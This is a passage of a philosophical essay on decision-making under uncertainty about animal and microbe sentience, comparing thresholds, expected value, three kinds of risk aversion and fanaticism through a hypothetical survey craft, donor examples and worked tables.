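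A threshold makes protection depend too much on tiny changes in credence near the threshold. Suppose the craft's threshold is 0.05 and its credence that the organisms can suffer rises from 0.049 to 0.051. The expected harm at the near site rises only from 49 units to 51, but the organisms go from no protection to proportionate protection. At 0.049, the craft was also accepting 49 units of expected harm to avoid a loss of 10.

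An expected-value agent can also switch abruptly. The craft has only two sites to choose from, and it switches between them at a credence of 0.01. But the two sites have almost the same expected value near that point, so a small error in the credence makes little difference to the expected loss. When someone picks the bar by judgement, the sites' expected values may not be close there, and a small error could matter more.

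The second argument is that the rule responds to the stakes. Sebo and Long compare two particle colliders, one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a black hole that swallows the planet and another with a one-in-a-hundred chance. An agent that assumes the harm will occur gives both risks the same weight. An agent that multiplies the harm by its probability gives the second risk ten times as much weight.

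A defender of thresholds could require a lower probability when the stakes are higher. A one in a thousand chance of destroying the world seems worth considering, while the same chance of stubbing a toe doesn't. Sebo and Long report the philosopher Bradley Monton's reply that the size of the harm already accounts for the difference. Avoiding a tiny risk to your toe may not be worth walking around a couch, but if another path is just as direct, you might as well take it. So we can explain why we usually ignore such risks without saying that they don't count.

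Multiplying also lets an agent choose between beings when it can't protect them all. Shriver (2020) imagines a team of volunteer firefighters with time to save only one group of animals: ten cows, fifteen chickens, fifty fish or seventy ants. Each animal they save will live for two more months in bland comfort, and the rest will suffocate. All four groups could be sentience candidates in Birch's sense, so the team can't use candidacy alone to decide which group to save.

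For each kind of animal, the firefighters need two numbers to multiply: their credence that it can suffer and an estimate of how much it can feel. The estimate is usually the animal's welfare range, which is the distance between the best and worst experiences it could have, compared with a human's. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that each animal would lose the same share of its range.

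| Animals | Number | Credence | Welfare range | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cows | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Chickens | 15 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.05 |
| Fish | 50 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Ants | 70 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

On these numbers, the team should save the cows. If a fish's welfare range were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the fish would score 7 and the team should save them instead. Multiplying always produces a ranking, but here the ranking depends on a number that nobody knows well. Sebo concluded in 2018 that if we accept either precaution or expected value, morality demands more of us than we might have thought, and we are more clueless about what it requires.

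### Where the numbers come from

One way to arrive at a credence is to divide confidence among theories of sentience. Suppose the craft's makers put 80% of their confidence in theories on which nothing built like the organisms could be sentient, and 20% in theories that would allow it. If they think the organisms have a one in ten chance of meeting the requirements of the theories in the second group, their credence that the organisms are sentient is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02.

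Markers then raise or lower the probability that a being can suffer. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo notes that some mantids go on mating while another animal eats them alive, which suggests that they don't feel much, but that flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants. He ends up very unsure about insects. For plants and for nematodes, which have only a few hundred neurons, he settles on a low but non-zero probability, without giving a number.

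How far a marker should move a credence depends on how much more likely the marker is in a sentient being than in a non-sentient one. If the craft began at 0.01 and saw a behaviour twice as likely in sentient organisms, its credence should rise to about 0.02. That ratio is hard to estimate because we have no collection of strange organisms whose sentience is already settled. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a chess program can weigh the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, plausibly without being conscious. Someone who finds this convincing will treat an animal's trade-offs as weaker evidence than Birch does.

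The number of beings is easier to estimate, but counting them still raises philosophical questions. In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, Knutsson and Munthe ask whether an ant and an elephant that suffer equally badly should count equally. Someone could argue that the elephant should count as many subjects, because its brain could be seen as containing structures that resemble many ant brains. Sebo raises the possibility that an ant colony is a subject in addition to each of its ants. The formula also assumes that harms to separate beings add up. The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers matter in this way, and would have flipped a coin to decide between saving one person and saving fifty others.

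The harm to each being is the hardest input to estimate. It depends on the being's welfare range, how much of that range the harm takes up and how long the harm lasts. Philosophers have often assumed that animals with simpler minds suffer less. Peter Vallentyne's reason was that humans seem to have more of the relevant neurons than mice, while Daniel Dennett thought that the capacity to suffer depends on having wide-ranging desires and expectations. But the biologist Donald Broom concluded that a given pain may sometimes be worse for a fish than for a human. Knutsson and Munthe found mostly speculation and little knowledge on the subject.

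Philosophers also disagree about how to use a welfare range. Peter Singer would save an elephant over a mouse because the elephant can suffer more, but he would give equal suffering equal weight in either animal. Shelly Kagan thinks the same amount of suffering may also matter more in the elephant, because of its greater sentience or agency. An agent that followed Kagan would need to add a multiplier for moral status to the formula.

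The best-known attempt to supply figures is the Moral Weight Project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Its researchers listed dozens of traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, checked which species have them, and used several models to turn the results into welfare ranges, assuming that welfare consists of pleasure and pain. In their 2023 estimates, the median for a chicken was about a third of a human's range, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to about 0.87. The median for shrimp was about 0.03, with an interval from roughly zero to slightly more than a human's range. An agent that uses these figures must check whether they already include the chance that the animal isn't sentient. If they do, multiplying them by the agent's own probability that the animal is sentient would count the same doubt twice.

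Wide intervals matter because the rule uses the average of the possible values, which can be far from the most likely one. Suppose the craft's makers think there is a 90% chance that the harm to each sentient organism would be 0.0001 units, and a 10% chance that it would be 0.0091. The average is 0.001, the figure in the example, and 91% of it comes from the possibility they consider unlikely. If the lower figure is right, the expected harm at the near site is 2 units and the trip to the far site isn't worth making.

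### Whether there is a common scale

The formula yields a decision only if the possible harm and what would be lost by avoiding it are in the same units, so Birch's doubt that real cases have a common scale directly challenges it. A real craft might have to compare possible suffering with lost scientific data, and its makers would have to say how many hours of pain a year of data is worth. In Knutsson and Munthe's example, not driving to visit a relative may spare the insects on the road but damage the relationship. They say it is hard to weigh the two in a way that isn't arbitrary, but they don't claim that comparing them is impossible.

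We can't avoid the comparison by declining to put numbers on it. If the craft takes the far site, it in effect treats the lost data as less important than the risk to the organisms. A citizens' panel makes the same kind of judgement when it calls a precaution proportionate. But this doesn't show that the exchange rate existed before anyone chose. Writing one panel's choice into a machine as a number would hide that another panel might have chosen differently.

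A better reply is that many decisions don't need an exact rate. Suppose the makers can say only that using the far site would be as bad as 1 to 50 units of suffering. With a million organisms, the break-even credence is then between 0.001 and 0.05, so a credence of 0.02 doesn't settle the choice. With ten million, the break-even credence is between 0.0001 and 0.005, which is below 0.02 throughout, so the craft should go to the far site whichever rate in the range is correct.

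The decision is even easier when a precaution takes very little time or effort. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood insisted that his students use cold or carbon dioxide to anaesthetise insects before experiments that might hurt them, which took a few extra minutes. Almost any plausible exchange rate would favour doing this. Knutsson and Munthe find cases like this convincing, but think that arguments for specific actions get weaker when the precaution uses resources that could do good elsewhere. The formula has to count that lost good against the precaution, and the loss is often as hard to measure as the suffering.

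### The two-envelopes problem

Even when everything at stake is suffering, the choice of unit can change the answer. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of wild animals, linked this problem to an old puzzle about money. You hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much as the other. If yours contains $100, the other seems equally likely to contain $50 or $200. That averages $125, so it seems you should swap. But you could have reasoned the same way if you had picked the other envelope.

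Now suppose you can spare either one human or ten chickens an hour of distress, and you are sure that chickens are sentient. You find two views equally likely. On one, a chicken's distress matters a hundredth as much as a human's, and on the other it matters just as much. You can average the two views using either a human or a chicken as the unit.

| Fixed unit | If a chicken matters 1/100 as much | If it matters equally | Average | Whom to spare |
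| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One human = 1 | A chicken is worth 0.01 | A chicken is worth 1 | A chicken is worth 0.505 humans | Ten chickens |
| One chicken = 1 | A human is worth 100 | A human is worth 1 | A human is worth 50.5 chickens | One human |

In human units, the ten chickens are worth 5.05 humans, so sparing them has the higher expected value. In chicken units, the human is worth 50.5 chickens, so sparing the human does. The choice reverses even though the beliefs are the same in both rows, and this happens for any group of 2 to 50 chickens.

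This happens because the first view fixes only a ratio, which we can write as 1 to 0.01 or as 100 to 1. On its own, that view has the same implications either way. But when we average it with another view, the larger numbers give it a hundred times as much influence.

The same thing can happen to the survey craft. Suppose its makers are split evenly on whether each organism, if sentient, would suffer 0.001 units or 0.00001. If they keep the original units, the average is 0.000505, the expected harm is 10.1 units, and the craft barely prefers the far site. If they instead measure everything in multiples of the harm to one organism, the expected harm at the near site is 20,000. The far site's 10-unit cost becomes either 10,000 or 1,000,000, which averages 505,000, so the craft prefers the near site by a wide margin.

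A natural response is to keep the human unit fixed, because we know from experience how bad human distress is and are unsure only about the chicken's. If that is right, the first row of the table is correct, and the second is wrong because it lets the badness of human distress vary between the two views.

That works fairly well for disagreements about fact, such as how intensely chickens feel, but less well for moral disagreements. Someone unsure whether Singer or Kagan is right might be certain how much a chicken feels and still not know how much weight that feeling deserves. Neither view provides a way to compare a unit of moral importance on Singer's scale with one on Kagan's. The makers of an unattended craft would have to choose which units it uses, and if they programmed it to calculate in only one, it would never detect that another gave the opposite answer.

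### The rebugnant conclusion

Multiplication can also give small animals enormous influence because there are so many of them. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that each has a 10% chance of being sentient and, if it is, has a millionth of a human's sentience. Together, insects would then have the weight of 10<sup>12</sup> humans, more than a hundred times the number of people alive.

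Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, applies this reasoning to a choice between whole populations. The title puns on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of people with excellent lives. In Sebo's version, if a population of ants would experience more total pleasure than a population of humans, we should bring about the ant population, all else being equal.

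Sebo accepts this in principle. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong explain that the article is based on classical utilitarianism. On that theory, the better outcome is the one with more total welfare, regardless of whether a few large animals or many small ones enjoy it. Sebo doesn't treat our sense that the humans must matter more as decisive. He argues elsewhere that intuitions about moral standing are unreliable because we judge from a human perspective and may overvalue the features that humans have.

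Sebo doesn't think we should start replacing people with ants. Many insects die soon after hatching, so their lives might contain more suffering than pleasure, and those lives could be hard to improve without humans to look after the insects. Humans might also settle the galaxy and create far more happy beings than we could by letting insects replace us now. Sebo says much the same about microbes, which are vast in number but have only a tiny chance of being sentient.

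These reasons are practical, and they could stop applying. Sebo expects that the best future population will probably consist of many more small beings or a few enormous ones, perhaps huge AI systems, rather than beings like us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that the recommendations in Sebo's later book are milder than its principles warrant. They also note that a reader who finds the rebugnant conclusion absurd can take it as proof that one of the principles behind it is false.

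If so, we can probably keep the principle of multiplying by a credence. The conclusion comes from adding small amounts of welfare together until they outweigh large ones, and it would follow even if we were certain that ants were sentient. An agent could discount harms by its credence and still hold that no number of very mild harms adds up to a grave one. But the craft would then need another reason to protect the organisms, since its case for the far site rests entirely on their number.

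## Three kinds of risk aversion and what each recommends

The expected-value rule treats a 2% chance of 1,000 units of harm as being as bad as a certain 20 units. Many people would rather accept the certain 20, which makes them risk averse. Decision theorists can build this attitude into the formula, so an agent can be cautious and still weigh harms against costs. A report on wild animals by Rethink Priorities (2023) distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion: aversion to the worst outcomes, to actions that fail to improve on the status quo, and to acting on uncertain probabilities. According to the report, these attitudes often lead to different choices.

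In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (2023), Clatterbuck works through the disagreement using a hypothetical choice between helping shrimp and helping people. Clatterbuck and Fischer's *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024), published in the journal *Ethics*, addresses the same subject.

### Shrimp or people

A donor can pay for one of two projects. The first would help 100 million farmed shrimp. If shrimp are sentient, each of their lives now contains −0.01 units of value, and the project would raise that to 0. The second would raise 1,000 people from 10 units each to 50. The donor thinks there is a 10% chance that shrimp are sentient. The shrimp project therefore has a 10% chance of adding 1,000,000 units and otherwise adds nothing, while the second project adds 40,000 units for certain.

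Clatterbuck scores each option by the total value it leaves in the world, so the suffering of unhelped shrimp counts against helping the people. The expected value is 10,000 for helping the shrimp, −50,000 for helping the people and −90,000 for doing nothing. Helping the shrimp therefore scores 60,000 more than helping the people.

Someone who dislikes this result could give human welfare extra weight. In this example, counting each unit of human welfare slightly more than 2.5 times would put the people first. Clatterbuck calls this view hierarchicalism and thinks it is hard to defend, because the size of the weight is arbitrary and because two identical pains would matter differently depending on who felt them. She asks instead whether risk aversion could justify helping the people while treating all welfare equally.

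### Avoiding the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility starts from an option's worst outcome and treats it as guaranteed. It then adds the improvement that a better outcome would bring, after shrinking the probability of getting it. Buchak's working example squares that probability. For an option with two possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one:

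score = worst outcome + *p*² × (better outcome − worst outcome)

With more than two outcomes, the formula multiplies each further improvement by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Without the squaring, it gives ordinary expected value.

Suppose a coin toss would win you $200 on heads and lose you $100 on tails. The expected gain is $50. The risk-weighted score is −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, so an agent with this attitude turns the bet down.

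If the donor helps the people, the worst outcome is that the shrimp are sentient and go on suffering, for a total of −950,000. There is a 0.9 chance that they feel nothing, which would bring the total to 50,000, or 1,000,000 more. The score is therefore −950,000 + 0.81 × 1,000,000, or −140,000. Helping the shrimp still scores 10,000, because the total is the same whether or not they are sentient. The advantage of helping the shrimp grows from 60,000 to 150,000.

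Squaring the 0.9 chance of the better outcome has the same effect as raising the chance of the worse one from 10% to 19%. Other theories get a similar result in different ways. Bottomley and Williamson's, for example, gives extra weight to outcomes with low value, whatever their probability.

### Avoiding futility

Clatterbuck also imagines Jane, a major donor who moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane's credence that the insects are sentient is only 0.01, but there are so many of them that moving the money has the higher expected value. A critic could object that Jane has almost certainly achieved nothing, when she could have been sure of helping children. This critic is also worried about risk, but about the risk of wasting the money.

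To model this attitude, Clatterbuck takes the value that would result from the action in each way the world might be and subtracts the value that would have resulted from doing nothing. She then applies the same squared weighting to these differences. Helping the people is certain to add 40,000, so it scores 40,000. Helping the shrimp adds nothing in the worst case and has a 0.1 chance of adding 1,000,000, so it scores 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, and now ranks below helping the people.

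| Option | Expected value | Worst-case aversion | Difference-making aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | −90,000 | −180,000 | 0 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help people | −50,000 | −140,000 | 40,000 |

The scores in the last column are measured from doing nothing, so they aren't comparable with those in the other two.

The ranking reverses because squaring always gives extra weight to the worse outcome. When the donor looks at totals, the worse outcome is that shrimp are suffering, and its 10% chance counts as 19%. When she looks at the difference she makes, the worse outcome is that shrimp feel nothing and the money is wasted, so the 10% chance that they are sentient counts as only 1%.

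The donor therefore needs a much higher credence before she helps the shrimp under difference-making aversion, about 0.2 compared with 0.04 under expected value and 0.02 under worst-case aversion. Clatterbuck deliberately chose figures that were unfavourable to small animals. Rethink Priorities' rough estimate of the probability that shrimp are sentient averages 0.426, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 0.7. At 0.426 the shrimp project wins under all three, so the reversal only happens if the donor is much more sceptical about shrimp sentience.

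An agent who wants to avoid futility will often choose as a hierarchicalist would, but she will respond differently to evidence. If she became confident that shrimp can suffer, she would start helping them, whereas a hierarchicalist could accept that they suffer and still give their suffering little weight. She might also spread her money over several species whose sentience is uncertain. If she gives each of five species an independent 10% chance of being sentient, the chance that at least one is sentient is about 41%. But if either all five inherited sentience from a common ancestor or none did, the chance stays at 10% and spreading the money doesn't help.

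### Adding chickens

Clatterbuck then adds a third project, which would help a million chickens, raising each from −1 unit to 1. She sets the credence that chickens are sentient at 0.9 and assumes that if shrimp are sentient, chickens are too.

| Option | Expected value | Worst-case aversion | Difference-making aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help shrimp | −890,000 | −980,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 810,000 | 650,000 | 1,620,000 |
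| Help people | −950,000 | −1,130,000 | 40,000 |

Clatterbuck lists 810,000 for the chickens in the last column, but 0.9 squared times the 2,000,000 units at stake is 1,620,000. The chickens rank first by a wide margin on either figure.

Chickens are both numerous and probably sentient, so helping them is likely to do a lot of good. Even under difference-making aversion, helping the chickens would rank above helping the people at any credence in chicken sentience above about 0.14. An agent with an option like this doesn't need to settle which kind of risk aversion is right. Clatterbuck acknowledges that people who turned to risk aversion to put humans first may not like this result.

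### The craft needs a default

The survey craft has no such option. Under worst-case aversion, the near site scores −1,000 + 0.98² × 1,000, or −39.6. The far site scores −10, because using it loses 10 units whether or not the organisms are sentient. The craft chooses the far site, as it would under expected value, but the gap between the two scores is wider. If each organism had an independent chance of being sentient, the near site would score about −20, as it does under expected value.

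Difference-making aversion is harder to apply because the craft needs a baseline to measure the difference from. A donor can use keeping her money as the baseline, but the craft must use one of the two sites.

Suppose the near site is the default. Switching to the far site makes things 10 units worse if the organisms feel nothing and 990 units better if they are sentient. Switching scores −10 + 0.02² × 1,000, or −9.6, and staying scores 0, so the craft stays at the near site.

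When the far site is the default instead, switching to the near site saves 10 units if the organisms feel nothing and makes things 990 units worse if they are sentient. The score is −990 + 0.98² × 1,000, or −29.6, so the craft rejects this switch too and goes to the far site.

| Rule | Credence above which the craft uses the far site |
| --- | --- |
| Expected value | 0.01 |
| Worst-case aversion | about 0.005 |
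| Difference-making aversion, far site as default | about 0.005 |
| Difference-making aversion, near site as default | 0.1 |

At any credence between about 0.005 and 0.1, a craft that is averse to making no difference will do whatever its makers labelled the default. The makers may not have thought of choosing the default as an ethical decision. The near site might be the default only because an engineer entered it first in the flight plan, or because it was cheaper and nobody had yet thought about the organisms.

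The makers could instead choose as the default a world in which they never launched the craft. Neither the harm nor the 10-unit cost would occur in that world, so the two sites would score −39.6 and −10, just as they do under worst-case aversion. The default could also be whatever the craft is already doing. A craft that had started work at the near site would then need a credence above 0.1 to leave (if leaving still cost 10 units), while one that had started at the far site would stay there at any credence above about 0.005. Two identical craft with identical evidence could therefore keep treating the organisms differently because they happened to land at different sites.

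A human donor who noticed this could reconsider the default she compares her options with. Nobody can change an unattended craft's default, threshold, credence or weights. Letting the craft choose its own default wouldn't solve the problem, because at a credence of 0.02 it could justify either site by calling that site the default.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) assumes for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" is well defined, but notes that if it isn't, that is already a reason to distrust attitudes that rely on it. An agent could instead compare its options directly with each other, but the paper says that combining this with risk aversion leads to cycles, in which an agent can prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

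### Whether it is about the agent or the world

Greaves and colleagues' main objection is that a benevolent agent wants the world to be better, which isn't the same as wanting to be the one who makes a difference. They illustrate this with a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world will contain 10 units of good on heads and 0 on tails. The agent can change this in one of two ways, the second of which involves some positive amount *x*.

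| Option | Total on heads | Total on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 | 20 + *x* |

Each option gives the world an even chance of ending up with 10 units. The other half of the time, A gives it 20 and B gives it 20 + *x*, where *x* is positive. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of good and a better chance of reaching some. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B has an even chance of making none. With the squared weighting, A scores 10 and B scores 5 + 0.25*x*, so the agent chooses A unless *x* is at least 20. For example, she would choose an even chance of 10 or 20 units for the world over an even chance of 10 or 39.

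Several agents with this attitude can do even worse together. Greaves and colleagues imagine Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both of them choose it, one will save four and the other none. With the squared weighting, the risky project scores only 1, so both prefer the safe one as long as its harm is equivalent to less than one life. If the harm is equivalent to half a life, together they save the equivalent of three lives, when two risky projects would certainly have saved four. The same could happen to a fleet of identical machines. Greaves and colleagues note that agents can avoid this if they care about the difference they make as a group, but then it is hard to say why the group should include only two people and not everyone.

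They suggest that people with this attitude may really want their own lives to be more meaningful. That wish is understandable in a donor, but the makers of a survey craft would have little reason to program it into the craft.

Clatterbuck replies that the attitude needn't be about oneself, since you might object to Jane's donation even though you had no part in it. Under expected value, an action that could lead to any of 1,000 futures can be fine even if only one of them is better than the status quo, provided that one is good enough. Clatterbuck suggests that we might also care how many are better, because it is good in itself for the future to be better than it would otherwise have been.

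This answers the charge of self-regard, but it doesn't remove the problem in the coin case. Option A improves on the status quo whichever way the coin lands, so an impartial observer who counted improved futures could still prefer it, although B gives the world better prospects. The observer would also have the craft's difficulty of saying what the status quo is. However, the objection from dominance doesn't apply to the choice between the craft's two sites. The near site has a better chance of avoiding any loss and the far site has a better chance of avoiding a disaster, so neither dominates the other.

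### Avoiding unknown probabilities

People who are ambiguity averse worry less about a low probability than about not knowing what the probability is. In Clatterbuck's example, Matt has seen a coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, while Pat knows nothing about the coin. Both put the chance of heads at 0.5, but Pat may refuse a bet that Matt accepts. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak treats ambiguity aversion as separate from risk avoidance, so an agent could have either attitude without the other.

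The evidence about shrimp is more like Pat's than Matt's. Clatterbuck concludes that someone averse to ambiguity should either help humans, whose sentience isn't in doubt, or pay for research into the minds of small animals. She cites Holden Karnofsky's argument that ordinary expected-value estimates favor projects we know little about, because the less we know about a project, the harder it is to rule out an unlikely but enormous payoff that raises the average.

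Clatterbuck offers no formal model of ambiguity aversion, but Greaves and colleagues describe one. The agent considers a range of probabilities instead of a single one and works out the highest and lowest expected value that the range allows:

score = α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value)

The number α runs from 0 to 1, and an α above 0.5 makes the agent averse to ambiguity.

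Suppose the donor thinks the probability that shrimp are sentient could be anything from 0.01 to 0.19. If she looks at the difference she makes, helping the people adds exactly 40,000, while helping the shrimp adds between 10,000 and 190,000 in expectation. She then helps the people if α is above about 0.83, as Clatterbuck expects. If she looks at totals instead, helping the people is the ambiguous option, with an expected total anywhere from −140,000 to 40,000. Helping the shrimp leaves a total of 10,000 whether or not they are sentient. An ambiguity-averse donor who cares about the state of the world should therefore help the shrimp.

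Greaves and colleagues make the same distinction about donors who prefer global health to reducing the risk of human extinction. The preference seems to follow from a dislike of ambiguity, but only if the ambiguity they dislike is about their own impact. Clatterbuck's third attitude therefore has no settled recommendation. If the survey craft considers totals, the far site is the unambiguous choice, since the loss there is 10 units at any credence, but if it considers differences, the unambiguous choice is whichever site is the default.

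### Which kind of caution Birch means

These differences matter for the precautionary rule because "erring on the side of caution" doesn't specify a kind of risk aversion. In *The varieties of precaution*, a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction among competing forms of risk aversion and the policies they lead to. He also asks Birch to justify the priority he gives to avoiding under-attribution with more attention to the kind of case, and to explain more fully why the framework's recommendations differ between cases.

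Birch's framework seems to contain more than one of these attitudes. His concern about overlooking suffering fits worst-case aversion. But he won't recommend precautions for a being we know almost nothing about, even if it might suffer terribly, which looks more like reluctance to act on poorly grounded probabilities. McClelland's worry that protecting insentient AI wastes resources is closer to difference-making aversion.

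Birch could reply that a citizens' panel should decide which risks it most wants to avoid. That is a reasonable answer for a government, which can ask the panel what it meant, but the makers of the survey craft would have to settle which risks to avoid before launch. If a panel told them only to "be cautious", they could write a program that avoided the worst case and sent the craft to the far site. They could also follow that instruction by writing a program that avoided futility and, with the near site as its default, left the craft where the organisms live.

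## Very small chances and very large numbers

Giving up 10 units to avoid a 0.02 chance of doing 1,000 units of harm doesn't look extreme. The same arithmetic is harder to accept when the credence is tiny and the numbers are enormous. Suppose the near site has 10<sup>15</sup> microbes instead of a million organisms. The craft's credence that they are sentient is one in a billion, and if they are, using the site would do 0.001 units of harm to each, as before. Using the far site still means losing 10 units.

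If the microbes are sentient, the total harm is 10<sup>12</sup> units, so the expected harm is 1,000. That is fifty times the expected harm in the original case, although the credence is 20 million times lower. Under the expected-value rule, the craft goes to the far site, and it would still go if that meant losing 999 units. A craft with a threshold of 0.05, or even 0.001, ignores the microbes.

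A bigger loss at the far site would only raise the number of microbes needed to outweigh it. If the craft stood to lose a million units there, more than 10<sup>18</sup> microbes would outweigh that loss, and for any loss the makers could name, some number of microbes would outweigh it. Letting a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh any ordinary good is called fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it for bad outcomes as well as good ones: however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

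Risk aversion doesn't prevent this. Under worst-case aversion, the microbes count for about 2,000 units instead of 1,000. A craft that is averse to making no difference, with the near site as its default, would ignore 10<sup>15</sup> microbes but switch sites for more than 10<sup>22</sup>. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that although Buchak's formula shrinks a small probability further, a large enough payoff can still make up for it.

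### Pascal's bugging

The best-known case of this kind is "Pascal's mugging", which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) takes from Nick Bostrom. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. You don't believe him, but unless your credence is exactly zero, he can keep raising the offer until paying has the higher expected value. Sebo's version, "Pascal's bugging", replaces the stranger with small animals and microbes, which are so numerous that even a very low chance of sentience might give them priority.

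Sebo won't set the probability at zero to avoid the conclusion, because some theories of consciousness, such as panpsychism, imply that microbes are conscious. He thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory but may be able to avoid it in practice. We may have no idea how to help such beings, and, as with the repugnant conclusion, the long-term future may give us reason to look after humans first. Sebo admits that this appeal to the future avoids one surprising conclusion by relying on another, that our duties to the distant future outweigh our duties to the present.

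Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote Sebo's remark that he shouldn't have to devote his life to the microbes on and in his body, and find its basis unclear. Sebo also calls our moral faculties outdated. If he is right, our reluctance to serve bacteria may be no better a guide to what we owe them than our intuitions about throwing rocks are to how light behaves near a black hole.

Neither practical reply helps much in the case of the survey craft. The craft doesn't need to know how to make microbes' lives go well, because it can spare them all by landing elsewhere. Indirect effects might change the result, for instance if the survey data could one day help a vast number of other beings. But then the makers would be weighing one small chance of an enormous outcome against another.

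### The chain of small trades

Many people think the expected-value rule must be wrong about such cases, but *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues, without assuming expected value, that avoiding fanaticism has worse implications than they realise. In its opening example, you can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and your money would have a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value would favour the research even if that chance were one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson finds this choice intuitively wrong, but he defends it.

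One argument for doing so uses a chain of small trades. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.998, and so on, always offering ten times as many years for a 0.1% lower chance. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

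The chain also applies to suffering. A 0.999 chance of 100 units of harm seems worse than a certain harm of 10 units, and a 0.998 chance of 1,000 units seems worse still.

| Trades | Harm in units | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.997 |
| about 20,700 | a number with over 20,000 digits | about one in a billion |

If every step makes things worse, and being worse carries over from step to step, then the last row is worse than the first. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either deny that being worse carries over, which Beckstead and Thomas mention but don't pursue, or hold that at some step no increase in the harm, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call the second view "timid".

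Timidity is harder to defend than it looks, as a raffle shows. Suppose a winning ticket would set off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives, and the chance of winning is 0.1. A first change to the mechanism makes it save 10,000 lives, or 999 if it malfunctions, which happens 1% of the time. A second makes it save 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. With each change, a winning ticket almost certainly saves ten times as many lives as before, and at worst one fewer. After 1,000 changes, a malfunction saves nobody, and you have a 0.099 chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people. Someone who still prefers the original 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 has to say which change was a mistake.

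The argument is strong, but it shows less about the microbes than it seems to. It shows that a one in a billion chance of *some* harm is worse than losing 10 units, but the harm at the bottom of the table is unimaginably larger than the 10<sup>12</sup> units at stake for the craft. If the same number of trades ended at 10<sup>12</sup>, each would lower the probability by 0.1% and raise the harm by only about 0.12%. Few people have a firm intuition about a trade that close. A designer could therefore accept the whole chain and still send the craft to the near site, provided that the craft would avoid that site if some far larger harm were at stake.

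Wilkinson also doubts that our aversion to fanaticism is good evidence against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Perhaps we reject fanatical bets only because we usually treat small chances as zero.

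### The case for ignoring small chances

Other philosophers think the habit is sound. Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended it in 1714, and Bradley Monton revives it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because we only live once. Multiplying probabilities by stakes works well on average over many repetitions, but someone who keeps betting on long shots will probably lose everything first.

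Wilkinson replies that this is a better reason for prudence about your own life than for caution about the world. How the world goes depends on countless decisions by many agents, and with enough repetitions even fanatical bets come out ahead. But that could take a very long time. The craft would have to meet about 690 million independent kinds of microbe, each with a one in a billion chance of sentience, before there was an even chance that at least one of them could suffer.

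Clatterbuck offers a different defence in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*. She separates known chances from credences that mostly express ignorance. At a well-run casino, you know that the roulette wheel has a one in 38 chance of landing on 12, but you have no model on which one mugger in a billion pays up. She compares the evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which you can't use to tell whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide. When we can't distinguish a very small probability from zero on our evidence, she argues, we may treat it as zero.

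This fits the microbes well, because nobody could have measured a one in a billion chance that they are sentient. The makers had no evidence for choosing that number over one in a trillion or one in ten million, but the decision depends on which they chose. At one in a trillion, the expected harm would be 1 unit and the craft would use the near site. At one in ten million, the expected harm would be 100,000 units.

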